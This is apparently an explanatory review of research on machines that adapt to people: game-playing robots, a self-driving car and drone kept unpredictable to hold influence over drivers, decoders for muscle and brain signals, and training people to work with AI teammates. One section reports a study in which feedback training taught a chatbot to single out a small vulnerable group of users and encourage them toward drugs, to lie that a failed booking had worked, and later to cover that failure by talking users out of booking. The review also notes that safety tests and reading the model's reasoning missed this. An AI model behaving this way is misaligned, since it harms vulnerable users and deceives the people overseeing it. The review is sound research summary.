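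The steering machine had no model of the person and needed only the person's actions and its own costs. In the remaining experiment, the machine added a small constant to its number in one of each pair of trials to estimate how the person would respond, then chose its best reply to that estimate. But people adapted, and play moved toward an outcome that was better for them and worse for the machine. The change was clear in how people responded to the machine, though not in the numbers they chose. Modeling a person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exploiting them.

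Other systems estimate a person's cost function directly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people alternated between working actively on a tracking task and letting the machine do it. The software's estimate of how much each person cared about position leveled off within about 15 seconds of active work and dropped quickly when the person became passive. Researchers have also applied the theory of these games to [devices that people control with muscle signals](#).

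### People learn to avoid a pushy robot

Each of Chasnov's games lasted less than 15 minutes. People may learn to resist a machine's influence if they encounter the machine often enough. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, studied this with a simulated self-driving car whose goal was to slow down the human driver without crashing. The car treated each encounter as a new Stackelberg game, in which it led and the person gave the best response. For instance, it would pull into the person's lane because it predicted that the person would brake.

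Forty-five people took part online, and 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress and lost points for crashing.

At first, people often gave way to the car. By the last encounter, the online participants chose to pass it more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The participants who drove got further along the road in all three settings. They had practiced alone until they reliably got expert scores, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the change. They had learned what the car would do and how to get around it.

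Sagheb and colleagues argue that the car failed because it was designed as if people always react in the same way. They propose a model with two layers: how the person is driving now, and the rule behind their reactions to the robot. A driver might brake the first few times the car cuts in, then start to accelerate to keep it out. A robot that plans with both layers accounts for how cutting in today will change how the person reacts next week.

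In a test of a simplified version, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each person encountered two drones, 25 times each. One drone always gave way at the same distance. The other earned extra reward for keeping people unsure of its goal, so it switched at random between giving way early and holding its course until the person was close. People let the unpredictable drone go first more often, and it spent less time backing up.

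Twenty people then drove alongside a car controlled by a fuller version of the planner, the original car, and a car with random noise added to its movements, meeting each car 60 times. The new planner slowed people down more than either of the others, and noise alone was not enough to maintain the influence. The new car also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the car with noise on the highway. People rated the new car as the least predictable of the three and felt they had to change their driving the most around it.

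The proposed remedy therefore preserves the robot's influence over people partly by keeping them from learning what it will do. Marvin, by contrast, was most useful to workers who could predict its mistakes. A pedestrian who can't tell when a drone will stop has good reason to wait, but may also misjudge it and get hurt.

The researchers call a robot influential if it gets more reward than before and the person behaves differently. Because this definition doesn't include the person's own interests, it doesn't distinguish harmful influence from influence that reduces collisions or slows people down when it should, as is sometimes the case. In the driving studies, people's interests conflicted with the robot's, since they scored points for the progress that the car was trying to prevent. People who learned to ignore such a car were better off, even though the influence had failed.

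### Manipulation that nobody planned

A language model can learn to influence people without anyone building a model of human adaptation into it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, the users rated the conversations, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot was then used in the next round.

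They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of the tests. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behavior in all four of the situations they studied:

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement, so the chatbot encouraged them.
- Users who asked for a booking could not see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to tell them that it had worked, or to talk them out of the trip.
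- Users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, got advice that left out the risks.
- Users with political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme the opinion.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first test with a mix of users in which only 2 percent would. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background information in the conversation. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the background hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result was the same without those hints.

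By Horvitz's rule, we would expect a mistake here only if the software misjudged what the user wanted. But this chatbot correctly judged what would please each user at that moment. The training went wrong because a thumbs up right after a conversation doesn't measure whether the advice helped the person.

The evidence is limited because all the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that determined which replies those users would reward. They admit that the test on advice was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The models are also small and old, though the same behavior appeared in Google's Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority, but it can't show how often commercial chatbots do so. Williams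 and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behavior, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users would find this much harder to recognize as a cover for a failed booking.

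### A budget for influence

Some researchers have proposed a numerical limit on how far a machine may change a person. *Co-Alignment* puts one into the training objective. It compares how each partner behaves now with how that partner behaved at the start, and adds a penalty when the difference exceeds a budget. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a set of possible actions is the sum of

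*p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the current probability of an action and *q* is its original probability. Suppose someone originally chose the left bottle 90 percent of the time. If a robot's influence lowers this to 80 percent, the divergence is 0.04. If it lowers it to 50 percent, the divergence is 0.51. A budget of 0.1 would allow the first change and penalize the second.

The tests used a grid of 64 squares. One partner was a program standing in for the human, which the researchers trained along with the AI. It could see the whole map, while the AI moved through the map and saw only the squares nearby. They sent each other short messages from a fixed vocabulary. When both could adapt, they reached the goal in 85.5 percent of attempts, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI could. But in separate tests on variants of the method, the best variant succeeded only 15.6 percent of the time,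 which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

Developers can easily enforce the budget on a program because they can read and change its probabilities at any time. With a person, they would have to estimate both the original and current behavior from a limited number of choices. People also change for reasons unrelated to the machine.

The budget would have two problems even if the measurement were perfect. It treats good and bad changes the same, so it would penalize a tutor for teaching and might allow a small push toward something dangerous. It could also miss harm to a minority of users. If a chatbot moved 2 percent of its users from 90 percent to 50 percent and didn't affect the rest, the average divergence would be only 0.01. A budget for each user would catch this but would need far more data about each person.

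Developers also have a reason to set the budget high, because looser budgets led to more success than tighter ones in the grid tests. The paper's stated limitations are that it doesn't settle how much influence an AI should have on human thinking and that its tests covered only short episodes of up to 80 steps.

### Whether anyone can check

Developers can fairly easily test whether a robot gives in to stubborn people by running it with simulated users who never switch and counting how often it does what they want. This test would have shown that the robot arm sometimes kept going to its own bottle. It wouldn't show how real people respond, but a robot that overrules a simulated user who never gives in will probably overrule some real users.

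Chasnov and colleagues suggest that restricting learning algorithms may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's. In their game, the machine steered people by varying how it responded and keeping whatever improved its own results. A rule could forbid this method, and an inspector with access to the code could check for it. But companies test new designs in much the same way, and many of those designs benefit users. A more practical rule might restrict what the machine can optimize. For example, it could allow a company to vary a chatbot's answers to learn which ones solve people's problems, but not which ones keep them talking.

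Standard safety tests can entirely miss a chatbot's influence on users. Williams and colleagues ran their most harmful chatbots through public tests for flattery and toxic language, and many scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference from the scores before training. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores of chatbots that still encouraged harmful behavior, which could give developers false confidence.

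Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer might see that the advice was bad but could not tell from the reasoning why the chatbot gave it. Another language model was good at spotting obvious harm, such as encouragement to take drugs, but often missed subtler harm, such as talking users out of a booking. It also needed conversations like those used in training, which outsiders don't usually have.

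Testing whether people can predict a system's behavior could detect influence that depends on keeping them confused. If people meet a robot dozens of times and still can't say when it will give way, its designers should have to explain why. But the test could miss other kinds of influence, because people might predict a flattering chatbot very well and still follow its advice.

The most direct check is to compare users' outcomes. A company could randomly assign some users to a version that doesn't learn from their feedback, and later ask both groups whether the advice had helped and whether they would make the same decision again. Besides comparing averages, it would have to look for small groups who did much worse. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 200 of them, and the company might not know which ones they were. Large chatbot companies have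 enough users to do this. An outside auditor would need the companies' cooperation, because they control the assignment and the records of what the chatbot told each user.

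## Tuning a decoder that learns while its user learns

A decoder is the algorithm that turns brain or muscle signals into commands for a device, such as a prosthetic hand or a computer cursor. The user sees at once whether an attempt worked, and adjusts within seconds. If the decoder is learning too, it may adapt to a habit that the user is already dropping. Designers have to decide how much of the learning to leave to the user and how much to the decoder, and how fast the decoder should change.

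Much of this research aims to help people with paralysis or amputations, but healthy people now use decoders too. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) gives the example of wristbands that read muscle signals so people can control electronics with small finger movements.

### From signals to movement

Suppose someone moves a cursor by tensing the muscles of one forearm. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscles' electrical activity, and software reduces each signal to a number for its strength. The simplest decoders multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

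*v* = *Du*

Here *u* is the list of signal strengths, *D* is a table of weights with one row for each direction, and *v* is the cursor's velocity. If two electrodes read 10 and 4, and their horizontal weights are 0.5 and −1, the cursor moves right at 0.5 × 10 − 1 × 4 = 1 centimeter per second. A second row of weights sets the vertical speed. With 64 electrodes, the decoder needs 128 weights.

Developers often set a decoder's first weights in a calibration session. The user attempts or imagines a series of movements, and the software finds the weights that best reproduce those movements from the recorded signals. But a decoder that does well on recordings may not do well in use, when the user can see its mistakes and correct them. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* (Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour, 2019) found that accuracy on recordings did not reliably predict how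 well people controlled a robotic hand. The 10 able-bodied participants and two amputees also improved with practice, although the decoder was fixed and used natural finger movements.

### Why a decoder goes out of date

Muscle signals change when the user gets tired, sweats or holds the arm differently, or when an electrode slips. Signals from brain implants drift as the electrodes shift or wear out and as the neurons change.

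In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured this drift in 73 sessions over five years with one man in a clinical trial of brain implants. Sometimes the average activity on an electrode changed, which pushed the cursor steadily in one direction. After one or two weeks, the typical push was 79 percent as strong as the man's own signal at full effort, which made control almost impossible. Software can correct this by subtracting the new average. In other cases, neurons that had been most active for one direction of movement became most active for another, and the decoder needed new weights.

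Keeping the weights fixed therefore doesn't keep the device's behavior fixed. As the signals drift, the same intention produces a different movement.

### One update, with numbers

Standard recalibration interrupts the user, who has to stop and follow targets on a screen. Software can instead adjust the weights during use if it knows or can guess what the user is trying to do. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes a decoder that updated about every 20 seconds while people followed a moving target. The software assumed that they always wanted to move the cursor toward the target. It found the weights, *D*\*, that would have done this best over the previous 20 seconds, with an adjustment to keep them small, and blended them with the old ones:

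new *D* = *α* × old *D* + (1 − *α*) × *D*\*

Madduri calls *α* the learning rate, but a higher *α* slows learning because it keeps more of the old decoder. Suppose the second electrode's horizontal weight was −1 and the best weight for the last 20 seconds was −0.2. The table shows the results for the same readings of 10 and 4 if the first electrode's weight stays at 0.5.

| | Old decoder | Slow update (*α* = 0.75) | Fast update (*α* = 0.25) | Best fit |
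|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second electrode's weight | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Speed to the right (cm per second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

After the fast update, the same muscle activity moves the cursor to the right more than three times as fast as before, so the user has to adjust suddenly.

If the best fit stayed at −0.2, the fast decoder would close about 94 percent of the gap in two updates, and the slow one would need eight updates to close 90 percent. But 20 seconds of signals also contain twitches and other noise, so the best fit varies between updates. If these variations are independent, the standard deviation of the fast decoder's weights is about twice that of the slow decoder's, because it is proportional to the square root of (1 − *α*)/(1 + *α*).

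### The case for a fixed decoder

In theory, a good enough decoder never needs to learn. Suppose the cursor moves correctly whenever the user's signal strength times the decoder's weight equals 1. A strong signal then works with a small weight, and a weak signal with a large one. In practice, noise and the limits of the user's body make some of these pairs better than others.

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that a designer can calculate the best pair of decoder and user signals in advance, give the user that decoder and let the user learn the matching signals. Co-adaptation, in which the user and the decoder take turns improving, searches through the same pairs and can't find a better one, so only the user needs to learn. In a simulator that needed no implant, people learned to match fixed decoders chosen this way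 and performed better, as the theory predicted.

The argument is sound as long as the designer knows what the user is trying to achieve and which signals the user can learn to produce, and the signals' basic properties do not drift. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the user's goals or limits, but point out that adaptive decoders have the same problem.

The argument also concerns the state the user and decoder eventually reach, not how long they take to reach it. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews research in which learning an unfamiliar fixed decoder took several days. Madduri cites a finding that people abandon over 40 percent of upper-limb prostheses, partly because the devices are hard to use. A decoder that would be best after a month is little help to someone who gives up in the first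 week, so there is a good case for adapting the decoder early even if a fixed one would eventually do as well.

### When both sides correct the same mistake

An adaptive decoder can take turns with the user or change while the user is still adjusting. When they take turns, the user practices with one set of weights before the software changes them. This gives the user time to learn each set, but the user has to put up with its faults until the next update. Simultaneous learning fixes faults sooner, but the user and the decoder may both correct the same one.

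Suppose the cursor moves half as far as the user intends. The user doubles the muscle signal while the decoder doubles the weight it gives that signal, and the cursor now moves twice as far as intended. If both then halve their values, the cursor again moves half as far as intended. They could repeat this forever, although each correction would have been right if the other side had not changed.

More generally, suppose the user corrects a fraction *r* of the error in each round and the decoder corrects a fraction *s*, with the error counted in doublings or halvings. The remaining error is

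old error × (1 − *r* − *s*)

If a beginner corrects 20 percent of an error and the decoder corrects 70 percent, 10 percent remains. With an experienced user who corrects 90 percent, the same decoder causes an overshoot of 60 percent of the original error. If the two fractions corrected, *r* and *s*, add up to 2 or more, the pair never settles. Real users react late and inconsistently, so the safe range is probably narrower than this.

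The right speed for the decoder therefore depends on how fast the user learns. Madduri cites an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which people tracked a target with a mouse. The results supported their model's prediction that the decoder works best when its learning rate stays within a certain range.

### Why retraining every day can waste practice

People can keep a skill they have learned with a stable decoder. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, control of a new decoder, once learned, can be recalled later and resists interference, much like an ordinary motor skill. If the software computes the decoder's weights from scratch every morning, the user may have to relearn part of what they practiced the day before.

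How much users have to relearn depends on how the decoder changes. If the new weights only cancel out the drift, the same intention produces the same movement as yesterday, so users have nothing to relearn. When researchers deliberately altered decoders, the brain adapted within a day if it could reuse its existing patterns of activity, but took several days if it had to produce new ones. These experiments didn't test daily recalibration, so the argument against it is indirect. Madduri also cites studies in which stable skills formed while the decoder was changing. The risk comes mainly from large changes that don't account for what the user has already learned, and blending the old and new weights limits that risk.

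### Varying the decoder's speed and effort

Madduri and colleagues published their experiment with muscle signals in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Fourteen people with no known motor disorders wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably. Each person did 16 five-minute trials, and the decoder started each trial with random weights. The researchers compared slow and fast updates (*α* = 0.75 and 0.25), two ranges of starting weights, and a low and a high penalty for decoder effort.

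The effort penalty is part of the cost that the decoder tries to minimize:

cost = tracking error + *λ* × (sum of the squared weights)

A larger *λ* favors smaller weights. If all the weights are half as large, the user needs twice as much muscle activity to move the cursor at the same speed. This would be tiring in everyday use, but a therapist might want it for someone rebuilding strength.

| What varied | Effect on tracking | Other effects |
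|---|---|---|
| Update speed | Error fell more with slow updates (*p* = 0.0001) | With fast updates, the user and decoder moved away from the ideal combination for stable control |
| Effort penalty (*λ* = 100 or 1,000) | No clear difference | The high penalty led to smaller weights, more user effort and a slower cursor |
| Starting weights | No clear difference | A slight effect on the combination that the user and decoder reached |

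The researchers had predicted the effects of update speed and effort with a cost game, in which the user and decoder each try to reduce their own costs, but the game did not predict how much people would vary. When the decoder had larger weights, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and went faster, and others did a bit of both. A product could let users choose the penalty, since it made no clear difference to how well they tracked the target.

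The result for update speed is evidence against very fast updates, but it doesn't show that slower is always better. In pilot tests, an *α* of 0.5 worked about as well as 0.75. Madduri notes that many successful decoders for brain implants adapt quickly, perhaps because their users are more experienced. The experiment also had no fixed decoder for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the decoder and how much from the user.

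Amy Orsborn, one of the senior authors, told Gillam that engineers previously had only ad hoc ways to design such systems. The experiment lets them predict the direction of some effects, but they still have to find the right values by testing.

### Whether the user really changed

To study how users adapted, Madduri estimated each person's control rule for every 20-second period by fitting a linear formula that predicted their muscle signals from the target's position and speed and the cursor's errors. Madduri took changes in the formula as evidence that the person had adapted.

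Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proves that such estimates don't uniquely identify what the user is doing. In the proof, one user follows the same rule throughout, while another keeps changing in ways that cancel out within each period. Both produce exactly the same estimates, so the method can miss a real change.

Waggoner also argues that the estimates can change even when the user does not. Suppose someone ignores errors below 1 centimeter and responds to larger ones in proportion to the excess. Early on, when the cursor is typically 5 centimeters off to one side or the other, the response has a strength of 4, or 0.8 per centimeter of error. Once the decoder improves and the errors shrink to 2 centimeters, the response has a strength of 1, or 0.5 per centimeter. A linear formula would make the person seem less responsive,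 even though they still respond by the same rule.

The second problem is more serious for claims about shaping users, but the formal proof covers only the first. If people followed a linear rule, with plenty of varied data and purely random noise, a better decoder alone would not shift the estimates. People are unlikely to meet those conditions exactly, so the objection is still a good one.

The objection doesn't undermine the finding that slow updates led to better tracking, because that finding is about the user and decoder together. An engineer who wants a more accurate cursor can use it without knowing which of the two changed, but a therapist who wants to retrain someone's muscles needs to know whether the user did.

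Waggoner mainly suggests adding small random changes to the decoder. Because these changes don't depend on the user's earlier behavior, the user's responses to them could help distinguish a new control rule from a new situation. The changes would probably make the cursor slightly harder to control. Waggoner also suggests longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often, and models that limit how a user can change from one moment to the next.

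A simpler check is to test people with the same fixed decoder before and after training. If they do better the second time, and their signals haven't drifted, they must have learned something.

### How quickly to forget old data

*Directional Forgetting for Stable Co-Adaptation in Myoelectric Control* (Yeung, Farina and Vujaklija, 2019) included this kind of check in a study of how decoders should discard old data. It followed up work by Hahne and colleagues in 2015, in which co-adaptation improved control for people born without part of an arm. The benefit depended heavily on a forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1. Each time the decoder gets a new reading, it multiplies the weight of all its earlier data by this number. With some values, the decoder fitted recent data so closely that people could no longer reach most of the screen.

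Small differences in the forgetting factor matter because readings come quickly. With a new reading every 40 milliseconds, as in Yeung's study, a factor of 0.995 halves the weight of old data in about 5.5 seconds of adaptation, and a factor of 0.93 halves it in about 0.4 seconds. If someone spends several seconds reaching for a target on the right, the decoder gets data only about moving right and gradually forgets what it learned about moving left, up and down. With directional forgetting, the decoder discounts old data only when new data cover the same kind of signal.

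Five able-bodied people with no experience of muscle control tried to reach 16 targets in each run, with 10 seconds for each target. The researchers kept the decoder fixed during the test runs and restored the original decoder before trying each new setting.

| Decoder | Average share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| Original, at the start | 51% |
| Original, at the end | 74% |
| Adapted with ordinary forgetting (0.995) | 80% |
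| Adapted with directional forgetting (0.995) | 85% |
| Adapted with directional forgetting (0.93 to 0.97) | 63–70% |

Practice alone raised the success rate by 23 percentage points. If the researchers had tested the original decoder only at the start, every adaptive setting would have seemed to help, but three of the directional settings did worse than practice alone. The researchers always retested the original decoder last, when people had practiced most, which gave it an advantage over the adaptive decoders. Directional forgetting at 0.995 still did better, which is promising, but the study was very small and the researchers did not test these success rates for statistical significance.

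The decoder also treated every signal as an attempt to reach the target. It began adapting after a person had been trying for five seconds, which may be when people start to experiment. If someone tensed a different muscle just to see what it did, the decoder would have wrongly adapted as if they were trying to reach the target.

### Two racers with few recalibrations

In the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology, racers used brain signals to control characters in a video game. Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018, *The Cybathlon BCI race*) trained two men with tetraplegia for several months, with sessions planned twice a week. The men wore electrodes on the scalp and imagined moving their hands or feet to send commands. The right command sped up the character and the wrong one slowed it down.

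The researchers recalibrated each man's decoder only twice. The table compares the first four racing sessions with the last four, which include the competition.

| | First racer | Second racer |
|---|---|---|
| Average race time | 139 to 117 seconds | 146 to 118 seconds |
| Correct commands | 54% to 94% | 82% to 97% |

The brain signals for moving the hands and feet also became easier to tell apart. This is more direct evidence that the users learned than faster race times are, because it comes from the signals before the decoder processes them.

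The second racer won the gold medal with a time of 125 seconds. The first racer set the competition record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round, but briefly lost control in the final and took 190 seconds. A character that received no commands would have finished in 162 seconds.

The study shows that two men with severe paralysis could keep improving for months without constant changes to their decoders. It can't show that rare recalibration was better, because neither man tried a decoder that updated more often and there was no control group.

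### Recalibration without known targets

Signals from brain implants may drift too much to leave the decoder alone for that long. Wilson and colleagues developed a method that recalibrates the decoder without asking the user to follow set targets. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence (here, the user's likely targets) from an observed one (the cursor's path). If the cursor moves steadily toward a corner, for example, the user probably wants something there. The software then retrains the decoder on these inferred targets, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

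In simulations of 60 days of drift, a user with the original decoder eventually needed an average of 9.6 seconds to reach each target. Regular updates with the new method cut this to 1.5 seconds, the same as recalibration on known targets. When the method had to correct all 60 days of drift at once, the user still needed 7.9 seconds. The method's guesses work only while the cursor still goes roughly where the user wants, so it is safer to correct drift often and in small steps.

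The researchers also tested the method for a month with the man whose signals they had studied. It consistently did better than a fixed decoder that corrected only for changes in average activity. With the fixed decoder, he took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, apparently because his brain signals had become more like those on the first day. Drift can therefore reverse, so it is worth keeping old decoders.

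The study had only one participant, and it measured how well he controlled the cursor, not how much he had to relearn. But it suggests that frequent recalibration can work well when it is meant to follow drift.

### Help from an AI copilot

A system can also help the user directly. Earlier systems pushed the cursor toward the target or kept it from straying too far. *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (Kao, 2025) presents a recent version of this idea.

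Hiremath, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography and intracortical microelectrode arrays*, cite an experiment in which such help sped up monkeys' learning. But in the reviewers' own experience with people, help about as strong as the brain signal can confuse users and even hinder learning, because users can't tell which movements are their own. The reviewers recommend adjusting the amount of help as the user's skill grows.

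A copilot also makes progress harder to measure, since the cursor may reach more targets because the copilot improved, even if the user and decoder did not. Developers can check by switching the copilot off for a few trials. Performance with the copilot matters more for someone who will always have it, but these trials still show how much control they would have if it failed.

### When to stop adapting

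Once a user can control the device well, further decoder updates offer less benefit and can still disrupt the user's skill. None of these experiments compared rules for when to stop adapting, but they suggest a sensible starting point. The decoder can adapt fairly quickly while a beginner has little control, then more slowly as the user improves. Developers can test the user regularly with the decoder's weights frozen, and leave them frozen once further updates no longer improve the results.

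Correcting for changes in average activity can continue, because it doesn't change the decoder's weights. If control gets worse again, developers should check for a loose electrode or a tired user before they restart the decoder's learning. Otherwise, the decoder may adapt to a temporary problem.

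## Training people to work in teams with autonomous agents

Unlike a decoder, which only carries out its user's commands, an autonomous agent in a team has its own part of the job, such as flying a drone while one person plans the route and another takes photographs. People working with it need to recognize its mistakes, as with any AI tool, and also coordinate with it.

### What a team member has to learn

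Team members have to learn what information the agent has and when it will send a message without being asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a technology company for five months. Members could add "#NoAgent" to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it, and teams could limit whom it messaged without being asked. Someone who didn't know about these settings might assume the agent had read about a change of plan, or wait for a warning it wasn't allowed to send.

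Team members also have to know who does what and how to take over from an agent. Automation can leave people less aware of the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes this to lapses in attention, lower engagement and poor feedback from the system. To take over well, team members need to know what the agent has done, how to stop it and what is unfinished.

### Measuring a shared mental model

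Team members share a mental model to the extent that they agree on how to do the job together, including who should do what and when. An agent's mental model is the part of its software that predicts what people will do and chooses its own actions.

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, measured agreement by asking people what a robot should do at each step and comparing their answers with the robot's plan:

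similarity = robot actions on which they agree / robot actions the job requires

If they agree on three of four actions, the similarity is 0.75. Both sides could agree on a bad plan and still get a high score.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the robot was about the person's next action, using entropy:

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible action. If the robot's software assigns a 50 percent chance each to placing a screw and waiting, the entropy is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.47 bits if one of them has a 90 percent chance. The full measure averages the entropy over the steps of the job.

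### Methods of practice

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Joint practice | People do the job with the agent when mistakes have no consequences |
| Swapping roles | The person and the agent do each other's part, then swap back |
| Rehearsing failures | The trainer makes the agent or the equipment fail, and the team has to recover |
| Coordination drills | The team practices sending the right information to the right member on time |
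| Debriefing | After a mission, the team goes through the log to find out what each member knew and when |

Most evidence for debriefing comes from all-human teams. When a team includes an agent, a trainer could use the log to find messages the agent misinterpreted and information nobody sent it.

### Joint practice or a written guide

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared practicing with an agent to reading about it. Sixty people, most of them regular video game players, each flew a simulated aircraft while an agent flew another. Each team had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons that some targets carried. Identifying a weapon risked damage, which the agent's aircraft could withstand better. Beforehand, 20 people read a six-page guide to the agent, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 did neither.

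Average scores over the next four rounds were nearly the same for the three groups (1,287, 1,295 and 1,275), but people who had read the guide or practiced sent the agent after weapons more often, especially in the first two rounds. Those who had read the guide often left all the danger to the agent, which was safe but made it impossible to earn the bonus for finishing early. People who had practiced were more willing to let the agent choose its own targets but reported more effort and frustration.

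Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a guide with structured practice and time to experiment, although they didn't test the combination. Trainers should also watch for micromanagement, because seven people gave the agent so many detailed commands that they neglected their own aircraft.

### Swapping roles with a robot

In Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed, while others wanted to place all three first. Nikolaidis and Shah asked 36 people for their preference, then started the robot with a plan that clearly differed from it.

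One group trained by swapping roles in a simulator:

1. The person placed the screws and the robot drilled them. The software used the person's actions to update its predictions of what they would do.
2. They swapped. The person drilled, while the robot placed screws as it predicted the person would. The software increased the value of the drilling actions that the person chose.
3. The software calculated a new plan, and they started again.

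The comparison group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot learned from these ratings. Both groups then did the job with a real robot.

| | Swapped roles | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of mental models | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
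| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the two timings cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot was drilling.

Swapping roles clearly worked better than rating the robot, but perhaps mostly because the robot learned more. People who swapped roles showed the robot exactly what they wanted by doing the drilling, while people who rated it indicated only whether its last action was good. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without watching the robot do their own job would help show how much people learned from the swap. Eight of the 36 people changed their preferred order during training, which may be a sign that they adapted too, but the researchers left those eight out of the entropy comparison.

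### Software pilots in simulated aircraft crews

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarizes three experiments in which crews used a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator told the pilot where to go, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. They communicated by text.

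In one experiment, ten crews had a software pilot, ten had an ordinary participant, and ten had a researcher who asked for information at the right moments. Crews with the software pilot more often waited for someone to ask before sharing information and were the least efficient at photographing targets. Crews with the researcher did best. One member's habits spread to the rest of the crew, an effect called entrainment.

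People's beliefs about the pilot may matter too. In another experiment, every pilot was human, but half of the 20 crews thought theirs was software. Those crews planned less and were less efficient. However, only the other crews had met their pilot, so the belief may not explain the whole difference.

In the remaining experiment, 20 crews went through ten missions with failures. Over time, they overcame more of the equipment failures, such as missing data on a screen, but fewer of the failures by the pilot, such as misunderstanding a message. Crews therefore didn't reliably learn from experience how to deal with a failing agent, though some of the later failures may have been harder.

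### Coordination drills and rehearsed failures

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether training could help crews work with a software pilot. They gave 30 crews a slide lesson and a 40-minute training mission, followed by five missions, four of which included failures. A hidden researcher played the software pilot.

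Ten crews did a coordination drill in which the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting important information. They also saw slides encouraging them to share what they knew. Another ten crews had training meant to set realistic expectations. They saw slides warning that the pilot made mistakes, and when it was slow to answer during the training mission, a researcher told them to resend the message. The last ten had basic training.

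The researchers measured coordination by dividing the number of messages that offered information by the number that asked for it. Crews who had done the drill scored higher than both other groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than crews with basic training and overcame more of the pilot's failures (*p* = 0.024).

The researchers had expected the drill to help crews handle equipment failures instead, but it made no clear difference. They suggest this was because crews had practiced only the normal sequence of messages. For example, when the photographer could no longer message the pilot, the crew had to send information through the navigator. In earlier research with all-human teams, disrupting the usual sequence during training had prepared people for new conditions, so trainers could try cutting a communication link during practice.

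The warnings about mistakes didn't clearly help crews overcome failures. They seemed to keep trust in the pilot steady on one survey question, but a longer questionnaire showed no clear difference. Each group had only ten crews, so even the better results need repeating.

### When the agent changes

Trained people still have to adjust if the agent starts to behave differently. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese report an experiment in which 60 people adapted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. They argue that designers should use this ability instead of expecting the AI to do all the adapting.

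A related experiment, *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, varied how much an AI teammate affected the team's shared resources. People's performance stopped improving when the AI's influence grew over time, but improved when it shrank. Trainers could therefore start with the agent doing more of the work and gradually hand that work to people. But people may do better because a less active AI leaves them more to do, so trainers should also check the whole team's results.

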